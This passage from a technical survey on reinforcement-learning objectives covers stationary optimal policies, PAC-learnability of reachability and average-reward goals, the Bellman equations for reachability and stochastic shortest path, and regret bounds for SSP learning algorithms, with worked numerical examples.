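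Even a bounded reward that depends on the whole history can't capture reachability under a fixed discount factor. The waiting argument still applies because distant steps add little to the sum. Alur and colleagues prove more generally that discounted reward machines can't replace all LTL goals if the environment stays unchanged. Combining a reward machine with average reward is more promising, and *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives translations of this kind that preserve optimal policies. However, Abel and Ho note that average reward is harder to compute than a discounted sum.

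### Questions to ask about a stated goal

- Is a later success worth less than an earlier one? If it is, how much less, and is the loss the same at every step? If a late success is worth just as much, a fixed discount factor is only an approximation, and the designer has to know how long success might take.
- What is it worth to do the same thing twice? If a step alone has utility u(t), which must not be 0, and the step repeated has utility u(t·t), the recursion gives γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. A delivery worth 10, with two in a row worth 19, has a factor of 0.9. If different steps give different factors, the discount must vary.
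- Could an earlier event reverse the order of two futures? If so, the state needs to record that event. The designer should count how many such facts there are before building the memory.
- Would the designer accept a tiny risk of the worst outcome for a certain gain? A refusal at every level of risk means that no single reward can represent the preference exactly. A very large penalty may come close.
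- Does the goal set a threshold for a probability or an average, such as "at most one expected collision a day"? This is a condition on the policy as a whole, and it calls for a constraint alongside the reward.
- Does the first million steps' performance matter if the agent runs for ever? If it doesn't, the long-run average is a candidate. If it does, the average alone is not enough.
- Will the same reward have to work in environments with unknown probabilities, and does the ranking of imperfect policies matter? A reward that picks out the best policy in one simulator may fail on both counts.

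## Checking that an objective can be solved and learned

An objective can describe a goal exactly and still be a poor one to train on. The best policy may need unlimited memory, or no fixed amount of experience may be enough to find a good policy. A designer can check for both problems before training, mostly by looking at the aggregator.

### Is some stationary deterministic policy optimal?

An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has only 4¹⁰ (about a million) stationary deterministic policies, so a computer could evaluate them all and keep the best. That isn't possible for policies with memory, because there are infinitely many. Many learning algorithms also output a policy that depends only on the current state, so they can't find an optimal policy that needs memory, however long they train.

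Gimbert shows in *Pure stationary optimal strategies in Markov decision processes* that if a bounded aggregator is prefix-independent and submixing, every finite MDP has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic.

To see what submixing means, cut two reward sequences u and v into finite pieces and lay the pieces down alternately, giving w = u₀v₀u₁v₁…. An aggregator f is submixing if, for every way of doing this,

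f(w) ≤ max{ f(u), f(v) }.

In other words, interleaving two sequences never scores higher than the better of the two, so an agent gains nothing by switching forever between two ways of behaving.

Gimbert and Kelmendi extend the theorem to two-player games. For a single agent, their proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Pick a state s with at least two actions and split its actions into two groups. Removing either group leaves a smaller MDP. By induction on the number of available choices, each smaller MDP has an optimal stationary deterministic policy.
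2. Take any policy in the full MDP and cut its runs at each visit to s. Every piece then starts with an action from one group or the other.
3. If the agent uses only one group from some point on, the rest of the run belongs to a smaller MDP. By prefix independence, the earlier part doesn't affect the score.
4. If the agent keeps using both groups, the run is an interleaving of two runs, one from each smaller MDP. By submixing, it scores no more than the better of the two.

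Either way, the full MDP is no better than the better of the two smaller ones. Most of the full proof extends this argument from single runs to expectations.

Several of the objectives above pass the test:

- **Limsup.** A reward value recurs for ever in w exactly when it recurs for ever in u or in v. The limsup of w is therefore the larger of the two limsups.
- **Liminf.** For the same reason, the liminf of w is the smaller of the two liminfs, which can't exceed the larger.
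- **Long-run average (limsup version).** The first n rewards of w consist of the first k rewards of u and the first n − k of v, for some k. Their mean is a weighted average of the means of these two parts, so it is at most the larger one. This still holds in the limit.
- **Reward per cost.** The argument for the average works here too, with each part weighted by its share of the total cost instead of its share of the steps. It needs every cost to be positive.

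The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The earlier sequence of one 1, two 0s, four 1s and so on has a liminf average of ⅓, because its running mean keeps falling to about ⅓. The same is true of the sequence with the 0s and 1s exchanged. Alternating rewards from the two sequences gives an average of ½, which is higher than either, so the liminf average is not submixing. It still has a stationary deterministic optimum in every finite MDP, because the versions of the average share such an optimum in these MDPs.

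Submixing alone isn't enough. The plain maximum, for example, is submixing but not prefix-independent. Suppose chance first gives the agent a reward of 0 or 5, and both outcomes lead to the same state, where the agent can take a safe 4 or gamble on 6 or 0 with equal probability. After a 0, the safe action gives an expected maximum of 4 and the gamble gives 3. After a 5, the safe action gives 5 and the gamble gives 5.5. The agent has to remember its first reward to choose correctly.

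### Objectives that need memory

Mean payoff combined with a hard parity condition fails the test. A parity condition assigns a whole number to each step and requires the highest number that occurs infinitely often to be odd. The simplest case is a requirement to keep returning to some state. The condition is hard if a run that breaks it gets a very low score, whatever its average payoff.

For example, a robot earns 1 for each step of work and 0 for each step at its charger. Its score is its average reward if it visits the charger infinitely often, and −1 otherwise. The best plan is to charge less and less often, such as at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, which scores 1. A stationary deterministic policy either never charges and scores −1, or charges every second step and scores ½. Going to the charger with probability 0.01 after each step of work scores about 0.99, which may be good enough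 in practice, but no policy with finite memory reaches 1.

Submixing fails here because an endless run of work scores −1 and an endless run of charging scores 0, but an interleaving of the two can score 1. Gimbert and Kelmendi note that the average remains submixing when combined with the opposite requirement, that the agent eventually stop visiting certain states.

Constraints can also rule out stationary policies. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, consider an agent that can stay where it is or leave, and leaving leads to a goal or a trap with equal probability. The designer wants to maximize the probability of reaching the goal while keeping the probability of never entering the trap at 0.9 or higher. The best policy therefore leaves with a total probability of 0.2. No stationary policy can do this because, as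 in the earlier "staying put" example, any positive probability of leaving at each step makes leaving certain eventually. The agent can instead make one random choice before the first step, leaving with probability 0.2 and otherwise staying forever.

The remaining objectives aren't prefix-independent, so they need separate arguments. For the discounted sum, the best action in the Bellman equation depends only on the current state, and this stays true when the discount factor varies but remains below 1. For reachability, suppose the agent stays in the goal once it arrives and gets a reward of 1 at each step there. As Wagner and colleagues point out, the expected long-run average is then the probability of reaching the goal, so the result for the average also applies to reachability. SSP needs some conditions on the costs and the policies, which the next section covers.

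### Is a finite amount of experience enough?

An objective is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm can, for any ε and δ, output a policy that is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of transitions it samples must stay within a bound that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. The same bound has to work for all transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them.

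In their 2023 paper on continuous objectives, Yang and colleagues prove that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. An objective f is uniformly continuous if for every ε there is a horizon H such that any two sequences that agree on their first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Everything after step H then matters very little, and the proof cuts it off:

1. Choose H so that sequences with the same first H steps differ in score by at most ε/3.
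2. Replace f with an objective that keeps the first H steps and fills in the rest with one fixed state and action, repeated for ever. This changes no run's score by more than ε/3.
3. Make the whole history part of the state, and pay the new score as a single reward at step H. The result is an ordinary problem with a fixed horizon.
4. Run a known PAC algorithm for such problems to within ε/3. The policy it finds is within ε of optimal for f, because the replacement can cost at most ε/3 in each direction.

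The third step makes the construction impractical. With 10 states, 4 actions and a horizon of 20, there are about 10³² histories. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the number of samples needed for a fixed-horizon problem grows in proportion to the number of states. The theorem guarantees that a bound exists, but a usable algorithm must exploit more of the objective's structure.

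The discounted sum passes this check because the total weight of the steps from H onwards shrinks towards 0 as H grows. The same holds for variable discounting if every factor is at most some γ below 1, but not if the factor can stay at 1 indefinitely, as in the earlier construction for reachability.

Reachability isn't continuous. A run that never reaches the goal scores 0, and a run that first reaches it just after step H scores 1. The two can agree for the first H steps, however large H is.

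A similar argument covers every prefix-independent objective that isn't constant. Suppose sequences x and y have different scores, and let z be the first H steps of x followed by all of y. By prefix independence, z has the same score as y. So x and z agree for H steps, but their scores differ by as much as those of x and y, however large H is. Gimbert's theorem and the continuity theorem can therefore both apply to an objective only if it gives every sequence the same score.

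An objective can also be learnable without having a simple optimal policy. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* gives an example in a version of temporal logic that discounts delays. The agent waits for a random number of steps k, enters a first room, stays there for m steps and moves to a second room for good. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, its score is the smaller of

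0.9ᵏ(1 − 0.99ᵐ) and 0.99ᵏ⁺ᵐ.

The first term favours a long stay and the second a short one. The best stay is about 127 steps after a wait of 10 steps, and about 203 after a wait of 20. Since k has no upper limit, an optimal policy needs an unlimited counter. But the objective is uniformly continuous, so it is PAC-learnable, and a policy with finite memory can come as close to optimal as the designer likes.

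### Why rare transitions prevent a guarantee

Failing the continuity test doesn't by itself show that an objective is unlearnable. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove separately that reachability is unlearnable, in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, using two MDPs. In the first, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p, and action 2 leads to a trap with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. The second MDP is the same except that action 1 can lead to the trap and action 2 to the goal.

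Always choosing the right action reaches the goal with probability 1, and always choosing the wrong one never does. Until the agent has seen a transition out of the start state, it can't tell the two MDPs apart. In N attempts, the probability of seeing no such transition is (1 − p)ᴺ. An algorithm that is near-optimal in both MDPs with probability at least 1 − δ therefore needs

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

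For δ = 0.1, this is 161 samples when p = 0.01 and about 1.6 million when p = 0.000001. Because p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment.

The discounted sum avoids this problem because, as in the earlier waiting example, even the right action scores close to 0 when p is tiny. The agent may still choose the wrong action, but the mistake barely affects the score.

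A similar pair is a counterexample for the long-run average, limsup and liminf. One action always keeps the agent in its start state and the other leads to a trap with probability p, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Each step gives a reward of 1 in the start state and 0 in the trap. Under all three objectives, a run scores 1 if the agent never leaves the start state and 0 if it does. The same is true of reward per cost if every step has a cost of 1.

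Yang and colleagues prove a more general result for linear temporal logic (LTL). A formula is PAC-learnable if and only if, for some fixed number N, the first N steps always determine whether it is true. "The light is on for the first two steps" qualifies, but "the agent eventually reaches the goal" and "the agent never enters the trap" don't. For any formula that doesn't qualify, there is a sequence such that, after any number of repetitions, some continuation would give the formula the opposite truth value from repeating the sequence forever. The proof puts this repeating sequence in place of the waiting state and the continuation behind the rare transition.

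In experiments with existing algorithms for LTL objectives on the two MDPs, the number of samples needed for a 90 per cent chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

For a formula that scores either 0 or 1, uniform continuity is equivalent to the score being settled after a fixed number of steps. Continuity is therefore both necessary and sufficient within LTL, but only sufficient for objectives in general. Yang and colleagues (2023) give an example that scores 0 for the sequence abaabaaab…, in which the blocks of a's keep growing, and 1 for every other sequence. This objective isn't continuous, but no stationary policy in a finite MDP produces that exact sequence with positive probability, so an algorithm can output any stationary policy without taking any samples. The example is artificial, and they know of no objective in use that resembles it.

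### Knowledge that restores a guarantee

The impossibility results require one sample bound for all environments. A designer who can rule out some environments may get a guarantee back.

The simplest useful fact to know is a lower limit on the non-zero transition probabilities. If none is below 0.01, 459 samples of an action give at least a 99 per cent chance of seeing any particular possible outcome. It also helps to know which transitions are possible, even without their probabilities. In the two MDPs above, a learner with that knowledge could identify the right action immediately.

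*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a measure of time instead. Under a stationary policy, the agent eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps visiting every state in that set. The ε-recurrence time T is the number of steps the agent needs to visit every state in such a set twice with probability at least 1 − ε. Given T, the algorithm needs a number of samples polynomial in T, 1/ε and the size of the MDP.

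A bound on the smallest transition probability also gives a bound on T, but it can be extremely loose. In the researchers' grid example, which has 12 states once the task's memory is included, T is 19, while the general formula with a smallest probability of 0.2 gives a bound of about 20 billion steps. Even with the correct T, the theorem requires about 71 million samples of each state and action. Far fewer may be enough in practice, since the program took roughly 40 minutes and every policy the researchers observed was optimal.

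More recent work gives nearly exact rates. Wagner and colleagues assume a simulator that can sample any action in any state, and compare how many samples each state-action pair needs, leaving out constants and logarithms:

- discounted sum: 1/((1 − γ)³ε²)
- long-run average: (B + D)/ε²
- reachability: B/ε²
- visiting a target state infinitely often: 1/p + B/ε²

Here B is an upper bound on the expected time before the agent settles into the states it will keep visiting. D is an upper bound on how much the rewards before then can vary, and p is a lower bound on certain transition probabilities. Wagner and colleagues also prove that the 1/p term is unavoidable.

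Suppose, for example, that one action leads to the target with probability p, another never does, and the agent returns from the target after one step. B is then at most 1, because the agent settles almost immediately. If p is small, the two actions have nearly the same average reward, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the average. But only the first action makes the agent visit the target infinitely often, so its limsup reward is 1, while the second action's is 0.

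Another way to recover a horizon for reachability is to bound the expected conditional distance, which is the expected number of steps to the goal in runs that reach it. If this distance is at most L, only a small share of successful runs can take much longer than L steps. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) uses a horizon of 2(L + 1)/ε, which is 1,020 steps for L = 50 and ε = 0.1. Its sample bound is polynomial but grows as 1/ε¹⁰, so halving ε multiplies it by about a thousand.

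*Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) instead assumes a minimum probability of reaching the goal within a fixed number of steps, and covers SSP as well as reachability. If that probability is at least 0.1 in every 50 steps, the chance that the agent has not reached the goal after 2,200 steps is below 1 per cent.

When the designer knows none of these quantities, the agent can guess. At stage k, the algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* assumes that no non-zero transition probability is below 1/2ᵏ, and it aims for an error and a failure probability of 1/2ᵏ. If the true minimum is 0.001, the assumption holds from stage 10 onwards. There are only finitely many stationary deterministic policies, so there is a gap between the best score and the next best. Once the permitted error is smaller than this gap, a near-optimal policy must be optimal. The failure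 probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and the algorithm eventually produces only optimal policies. However, the agent can't tell when this has happened, so the method gives no guarantee at any particular stopping time.

The designer can also change the objective. "Reach the goal within 500 steps" is learnable without extra knowledge, but reaching the goal at step 501 counts as a failure. The best action may also depend on how many steps are left, so the state has to include a clock.

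### The objectives compared

The second column assumes a finite MDP, and the third assumes that the agent knows only the states and actions.

| Objective | Is a stationary deterministic policy optimal? | PAC-learnable? | Knowledge that can give a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | Yes | Yes | None needed |
| Variable discounting, with all factors at most some γ below 1 | Yes | Yes | None needed |
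| Total reward over a fixed number of steps | Only if the state includes a clock | Yes | None needed |
| Long-run average | Yes | No | Limits on the settling time B and the reward variation D |
| Reward per cost | Yes, if all costs are positive | No | Probably the same as for the average |
| Limsup and liminf | Yes | No | The smallest transition probability or the recurrence time (proved for rewards of 0 and 1) |
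| Reachability | Yes | No | The smallest transition probability, the settling time B or the expected conditional distance |
| SSP | Yes, if all costs are positive and some policy reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state | No | A minimum probability of reaching the goal within a fixed number of steps |
| LTL formula | Not always, but finite memory is enough | Only if a fixed number of steps settles it | The smallest transition probability or the recurrence time |

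## Reaching a goal: probability and expected cost

The Bellman equation for the discounted sum has exactly one solution. Reachability and the stochastic shortest path (SSP) problem have similar equations without a discount factor, which may have extra solutions when the agent can loop forever. A designer therefore has to check the loops before trusting a solver. The designer also has to decide how to handle traps, the states from which the agent can't reach the goal, because reachability and SSP treat them very differently.

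### The equations for reachability

Let p(s) be the highest probability of ever reaching the goal from state s. It is 1 in every goal state, and in every other state it satisfies

p(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) p(s′).

Other numbers may satisfy these equations too. Suppose an agent can walk freely between two rooms. Room 1 has a door that leads to the goal with probability 0.6, and room 2 has one that leads there with probability 0.8. Otherwise both doors lead to a trap. The equations are

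- p(trap) = p(trap)
- p(room 1) = max{ p(room 2), 0.6 + 0.4 p(trap) }
- p(room 2) = max{ p(room 1), 0.8 + 0.2 p(trap) }

Any number solves the equation for the trap. We can easily fix this by searching the transition graph for states with no path to the goal and setting p to 0 there. But the equations for the two rooms still hold when both values equal any number x from 0.8 to 1, because each room's value can come from the other's. An agent that kept walking between the rooms would never reach the goal.

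The true probabilities are the smallest non-negative solution. Value iteration, which repeatedly puts the current estimates into the right-hand side, approaches them from below if it starts from 0 outside the goal, but it is hard to know when to stop. For example, if a state's only action reaches the goal with probability one in a million and otherwise stays in the same state, the true value is 1. The first round raises the estimate from 0 to only 0.000001, so a program that stops when the change is below 0.00001 would stop there. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, warn that value iteration stopped in this way can be arbitrarily far off, and they list software tools that still use this stopping rule.

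A second run that starts from 1 gives an upper bound, and the error is at most the gap between the two runs. In the rooms example, however, the lower estimate reaches 0.8 while the upper one stays at 1 forever.

The repair uses end components, the sets of states and actions within which the agent can stay for ever while visiting every state. Inside one, the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, so all its states have the same value. We can therefore collapse it:

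1. Find every end component outside the goal that isn't part of a larger one.
2. Replace its states with a single state.
3. Keep only the actions that can lead out of it. If there are none, the component is a trap and its value is 0.

In the collapsed model, every policy reaches the goal or a trap with probability 1, so the equations have only one solution. The upper and lower estimates both converge to it. The two rooms become one state with two doors, and its value is max{0.6, 0.8} = 0.8.

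Collapsing also helps with choosing the policy. In the original model, walking from room 2 to room 1 leads to a state with value 0.8, which is as good as taking the door. An agent that knows the correct values and picks any maximising action may therefore walk back and forth forever. In the collapsed model, walking isn't an option, so the agent has to pick a door.

In *On reachability of Markov chains*, Ávila and Junca (2018) instead solve reachability through the long-run average, using the reward described earlier of 1 per step in the goal. The same method covers reaching a set A before a set B if the designer makes both sets inescapable and gives the reward only in A. The problem is harder if the agent may enter B with probability at most ε and continue afterwards. The state must then record whether the agent has been in B, and for finite MDPs Ávila and Junca solve this enlarged problem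 by linear programming.

### The equation for expected cost

For SSP, let V(s) be the lowest expected total cost of reaching the goal from s. It is 0 at the goal, and elsewhere

V(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, give two conditions under which this equation can be trusted:

- At least one stationary policy is proper, meaning that it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state.
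- Every improper stationary policy has infinite expected cost from at least one state.

On a road map with no randomness, the first condition means that every junction has a route to the destination, and the second means that every cycle has a positive total cost. Individual costs may be negative. If every cost is positive, the second condition always holds.

Under these conditions, V is the only solution, value iteration converges to it from any starting values, and some optimal policy is stationary, deterministic and proper (for finitely many actions). The argument for uniqueness shows what the second condition does:

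1. Take any solution x, and let μ be a policy that picks a minimising action in every state. Substituting the equation into itself t times shows that x equals the expected cost of μ's first t steps plus the expected value of x at the state that follows.
2. The last part is bounded, because x has finitely many values. If μ were improper, the cost part would grow without limit from some state, which is impossible. So μ is proper.
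3. A proper policy ends at the goal, where x is 0. The last part therefore shrinks to 0, and x is the expected cost of μ.
4. Let x′ be another solution with policy μ′. Since x takes the minimum over actions, it can't exceed the cost of μ′, which is x′. By the same argument x′ can't exceed x, so they are equal.

Value iteration can converge slowly. In an example from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, an agent can stay where it is at a cost of 1 or go to the goal at a cost of 2, so each round replaces the estimate x with min{1 + x, 2}. Starting from −100, the estimate rises by 1 per round and takes 102 rounds to reach the correct value of 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, every round removes at least 10 per cent of the largest error. SSP has a similar guarantee if all stationary policies are proper.

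### Loops that cost nothing or less than nothing

Suppose the agent can wait at no cost or enter the goal at a cost of 1. The equation becomes V = min{V, 1}, and every number up to 1 solves it. Value iteration from 0 stays at 0, which is the total cost of waiting forever. Under the convention that a run which never arrives has infinite cost, the right answer is 1, but the equation is unchanged. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis point out that many problems about when to stop have this structure, because the agent incurs no cost until it stops.

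One repair is to add a small cost δ to every step. The equation becomes V = min{V + δ, 1 + δ}, and its only solution is 1 + δ, which approaches 1 as δ shrinks to 0. Guillot and Stauffer (2017), in *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, attribute this method to Bertsekas and Yu, who let δ shrink during the computation and obtain the best proper policy. A fixed δ can change the choice between proper policies. If one route costs 1 and takes a single step while another costs 0.9 and takes 1,000 steps, the longer route is better, but a δ of 0.001 raises the totals to 1.001 and 1.9. To keep the longer route better, δ would have to be below about 0.0001.

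A linear program can find the lowest expected cost without using δ. Its unknowns are the expected number of times the agent takes each action before reaching the goal. In the waiting example, let w and u be the expected numbers of waits and payments. If each wait counts as leaving the state and returning, the agent leaves w + u times and enters 1 + w times, including the start. These numbers must be equal, so u = 1 and the lowest cost is 1.

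Loops with negative cost are worse. If each wait earned the agent 1, then waiting n times before paying would cost 1 − n, and there would be no lowest cost. When transitions are random, the average cost of a loop matters. Suppose a round trip costs 2 and passes, with probability ½, a charging point worth 6 to the agent. The trip costs −1 on average, so the agent should keep repeating it forever. Guillot and Stauffer prove that if every state has a path to the goal and no loop has negative average cost, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal among those that reach the goal. A linear program can check for negative loops in polynomial time.

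If costs can be positive or negative, the expected total cost may be undefined. Suppose a coin flip sends the agent to a loop that costs 1 per step or to one that earns 1 per step. The total cost is then +∞ or −∞, each with probability 1/2, so it has no expectation. Main and Randour exclude shortest-path objectives with mixed signs from their results for this reason.

### A safe route and a risky route

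Suppose an agent has two routes, and every step costs 1. The safe route always reaches the goal in 20 steps. The risky route takes 2 steps and ends at the goal with probability 0.9 and in a trap with probability 0.1.

| Objective | Safe route | Risky route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 1 | 0.9 | Safe |
| SSP | 20 | ∞ | Safe |
| Mean cost of the successful runs | 20 | 2 | Risky |
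| Expected cost with a trap penalty of 100 | 20 | 12 | Risky |
| Expected cost with a trap penalty of 300 | 20 | 32 | Safe |
| Reward of 1 at the goal, γ = 0.99 | 0.818 | 0.882 | Risky |
| Reward of 1 at the goal, γ = 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.898 | Safe |

The mean cost of successful runs is always finite, which makes it convenient to report, but it excludes failed runs. A policy can therefore lower it by failing more often on the difficult runs.

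If the agent receives a penalty P on entering the trap, the risky route has an expected cost of 2 + 0.1P, which is below 20 when P is below 180. Ending the episode at the trap without a penalty sets P to 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer the goal to the trap. A third route that led into the trap in one step would then have the lowest expected cost.

With a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of γ per step, the safe route scores γ²⁰ and the risky route 0.9γ². The risky route scores higher when γ¹⁸ < 0.9, or γ below about 0.994. With the common choice of γ = 0.99, the agent therefore accepts a 10 per cent chance of permanent failure to save 18 steps. In general, if the risky route succeeds with probability q and saves n steps, the threshold is the n-th root of q. The threshold rises to about 0.9995 if the safe route takes 200 steps. It also rises as the risk gets smaller. If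 the risky route in the original example failed only once in 100 runs, the threshold would be about 0.9994, so even an agent with γ = 0.999 would take it.

Replacing the goal reward with a discounted cost doesn't help. Suppose every step costs 1, including steps in the trap. If the agent reaches the goal after T steps, its discounted cost is (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), and if it never does, the cost is 1/(1 − γ). Minimising the expected cost is the same as maximising the expected value of γᵀ, so the threshold is still 0.994. Discounting makes the trap's infinite cost finite, at most 100 when γ = 0.99. Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues (2019), in *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, object to discounting in SSP because it weakens the incentive to reach the goal at all.

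They also show when the long-run average can replace SSP. If all steps cost the same, the designer can return the agent to the start after each success and give a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The policy that reaches the goal fastest then has the highest average reward. In the route example, this policy takes the safe route, since an agent that keeps taking the risky one is eventually trapped and has an average reward of 0. The method can fail when costs are unequal. Suppose staying put costs 1 per step and going to the goal costs 3, after which a free step returns the agent to the start. Staying put has an average cost of 1 per step and going to the goal has an average cost of 1.5, so an agent that minimises average cost never reaches the goal.

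### When every policy risks a trap

If the safer route can also fail, with probability 0.01 after its 20 steps, then no policy is proper any more. Every policy has infinite expected cost, so SSP can't rank them. The designer has to decide how bad a trap is, and there are several ways to do it.

**An exit at a fixed cost.** *Reaching Goals is Hard* (Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2022) studies problems with an extra action that takes the agent from any state to the goal at a fixed cost J, so a proper policy always exists. In the example, the expected costs are 20 + 0.01J for the safer route and 2 + 0.1J for the risky one, so the safer route is better when J is above 200. If J is below about 2.2, it is best to take the extra action at the start.

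**Returning to the start at a cost.** Tarbouriech and colleagues let the agent return to the start and try again at a cost of J. The expected total cost C of the risky route, with as many attempts as needed, satisfies C = 2 + 0.1(J + C), so C = (2 + 0.1J)/0.9. The safer route's expected total cost is (20 + 0.01J)/0.99, which is lower when J is above 178. This approach suits a robot that someone can fetch, because J is then the cost of fetching it.

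**Probability first, cost second.** The designer can maximise the probability of success and use cost only to choose among the policies that achieve that maximum. In the example, this selects the safer route, which succeeds with probability 0.99 rather than 0.9, but it would also favour a million-step route over both if that route succeeded with probability 0.9901. In a given finite problem, a large enough J usually has the same effect, and Guillot and Stauffer note that artificial actions of prohibitive cost can put a combined safety and cost problem into SSP form. How large J must be depends on the differences in probability. The threshold in the example is 18 extra steps divided by 0.09, or 200, but it would be 180,000 if the probabilities differed by only 0.0001.

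Suppose the agent must succeed with probability 0.95 and should otherwise take as few steps as possible. It can choose the safer route with probability 5/9 and the risky one with probability 4/9, taking 12 steps on average to reach the goal or the trap. In the commuter example from Main and Randour, only a randomised policy can have both a more than 90 per cent chance of arriving on time and an expected travel time below 27. One such policy chooses at random between always waiting for the train and giving up after two attempts.

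With a deadline, the agent maximises the probability of reaching the goal within N steps. The risky route is better for N from 2 to 19, and the safer route is better for N of 20 or more. The designer needs a real reason for the deadline, because changing it slightly can reverse the choice of route.

If someone can rescue the agent, the most natural model is a paid return with the actual cost of rescue. If a trap is permanent, a required probability of reaching the goal is usually easier to justify than a value for J.

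### Learning while paying the costs

Theorists usually measure how well an agent learns SSP by its regret. The agent knows the costs but not the transition probabilities, and it completes K episodes, each of which ends only at the goal. Its regret is its total cost over the K episodes minus K times the optimal expected cost.

The bounds below assume costs between 0 and 1 and use these quantities:

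- S and A, the numbers of states and actions
- c_min, the lowest cost of any action
- B⋆, the optimal policy's expected cost from the worst starting state
- T⋆, the expected number of steps that the optimal policy takes from the worst starting state
- D, the diameter, which is the expected number of steps from the worst starting state when the agent goes to the goal as fast as it can

They always satisfy B⋆ ≤ D ≤ T⋆ ≤ B⋆/c_min.

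An agent that follows one policy for a whole episode could pick an improper one and never reach the goal, so it must be able to switch policies during the episode. In 2019, Tarbouriech and colleagues presented UC-SSP, the first algorithm for general SSP problems whose average regret per episode shrinks to 0. It maintains a set of transition probabilities consistent with its data and plans for the most favourable of them. It also computes a time limit for each episode k, chosen so that under those probabilities the chance of not reaching the goal in time is at most 1/√k. If the agent exceeds the limit, it ignores the costs and tries to reach the goal as fast as possible. The analysis assumes positive costs and a finite diameter.

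*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) removed c_min from the main term of the regret bound. It handles zero costs by raising every cost to at least a small ε, which shrinks as the number of episodes grows. The paper also proved that any algorithm has a regret of at least a constant times B⋆√(SAK) in the worst case, which left a gap of √S between the upper and lower bounds. *Minimax Regret for Stochastic Shortest Path* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2021) closed the gap, but its algorithm needs B⋆ and T⋆ as inputs.

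In *Stochastic Shortest Path*, Tarbouriech, Du and colleagues (2021) reached the same rate without either. Their algorithm, EB-SSP, lowers its cost estimates for rarely tried actions, and its model gives every action a small extra probability of jumping to the goal. All policies are then proper in the model, so the Bellman equation has a single solution. The extra probability shrinks as data accumulate.

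Most recently, *OPSRL-SSP* (Xu, Wei and Chen, 2026) proved that a form of posterior sampling, in which the agent draws plausible transition probabilities at random and plans with them, achieves the optimal rate. An earlier method of this kind had an extra factor of √S in its bound. The new algorithm draws several candidate transition probabilities for each action and uses the most favourable. It was competitive with the earlier method and the best optimistic algorithms in tests on random MDPs and grid worlds, so its main advance is the tighter bound.

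The last column compares the bounds for S = 100, A = 4, c_min = 0.1 and B⋆ = D = T⋆ = 20. It shows how many episodes each bound requires before the average excess cost is at most 1 per episode, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Main term | Other term | Must know | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC-SSP, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2019) | DS√(DAK/c_min) | S²AD² | The range of costs | 3.2 billion |
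| Cohen and colleagues (2020) | B⋆S√(AK) | S²A√(B⋆³/c_min) | B⋆, if some costs are 0 | 35 million |
| Cohen and colleagues (2021) | B⋆√(SAK) | T⋆⁴S²A | B⋆ and T⋆ | 6.4 billion |
| EB-SSP, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2021) | B⋆√(SAK) | B⋆³S³A | Nothing | 32 billion |
| EB-SSP, given B⋆ | B⋆√(SAK) | B⋆S²A | B⋆ | 1.2 million |
| Xu and colleagues (2026) | B⋆√(SAK) | B⋆S²A | B⋆ | 1.2 million |

The last four rows have the same main term, which alone would require only 160,000 episodes. The other term doesn't grow with K, and theorists often treat it as secondary, but at this size it makes most of the difference. These worst-case guarantees don't predict how long training will take, but they do suggest that a rough upper bound on the optimal cost is worth having.

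The costs may also change from one episode to the next. *Stochastic Shortest Path with Sparse Adversarial Costs* (Johnson, Rumi and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where an adversary sets the costs and the agent sees all of them after each episode. A driver, for example, knows the roads but not where today's traffic jams are. If at most M state-action pairs have a non-zero cost in any episode, and the agent knows the transition probabilities, its regret can be of order √(DKT⋆ log(MT⋆)). Earlier bounds had SA in place of M. With the numbers above and M = 10, the new bound is about 23 per cent lower. If the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, the worst-case regret is at least of order D√(SAK), even when M = 1.

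### Finding one good policy

An SSP algorithm with low regret doesn't give the designer a policy to deploy, because it may use several policies within an episode, and none of them has to be proper. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2021) therefore studies how many simulator samples it takes to find a policy whose expected cost is within ε of optimal from every state. The simulator can sample any action in any state.

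Errors in the estimated model matter more in SSP than under discounting. Suppose the estimated probabilities for each action are off by at most η in total. A policy's discounted value changes by at most about η/(1 − γ)². For SSP, let V be the policy's highest expected cost in the estimated model. The error in expected cost is at most 7ηV²/c_min, but this bound requires ηV ≤ 2c_min. With V = 20 and c_min = 0.1, η must be at most 0.01. Without that condition, a policy that always reaches the goal in the estimated model might never reach it in reality.

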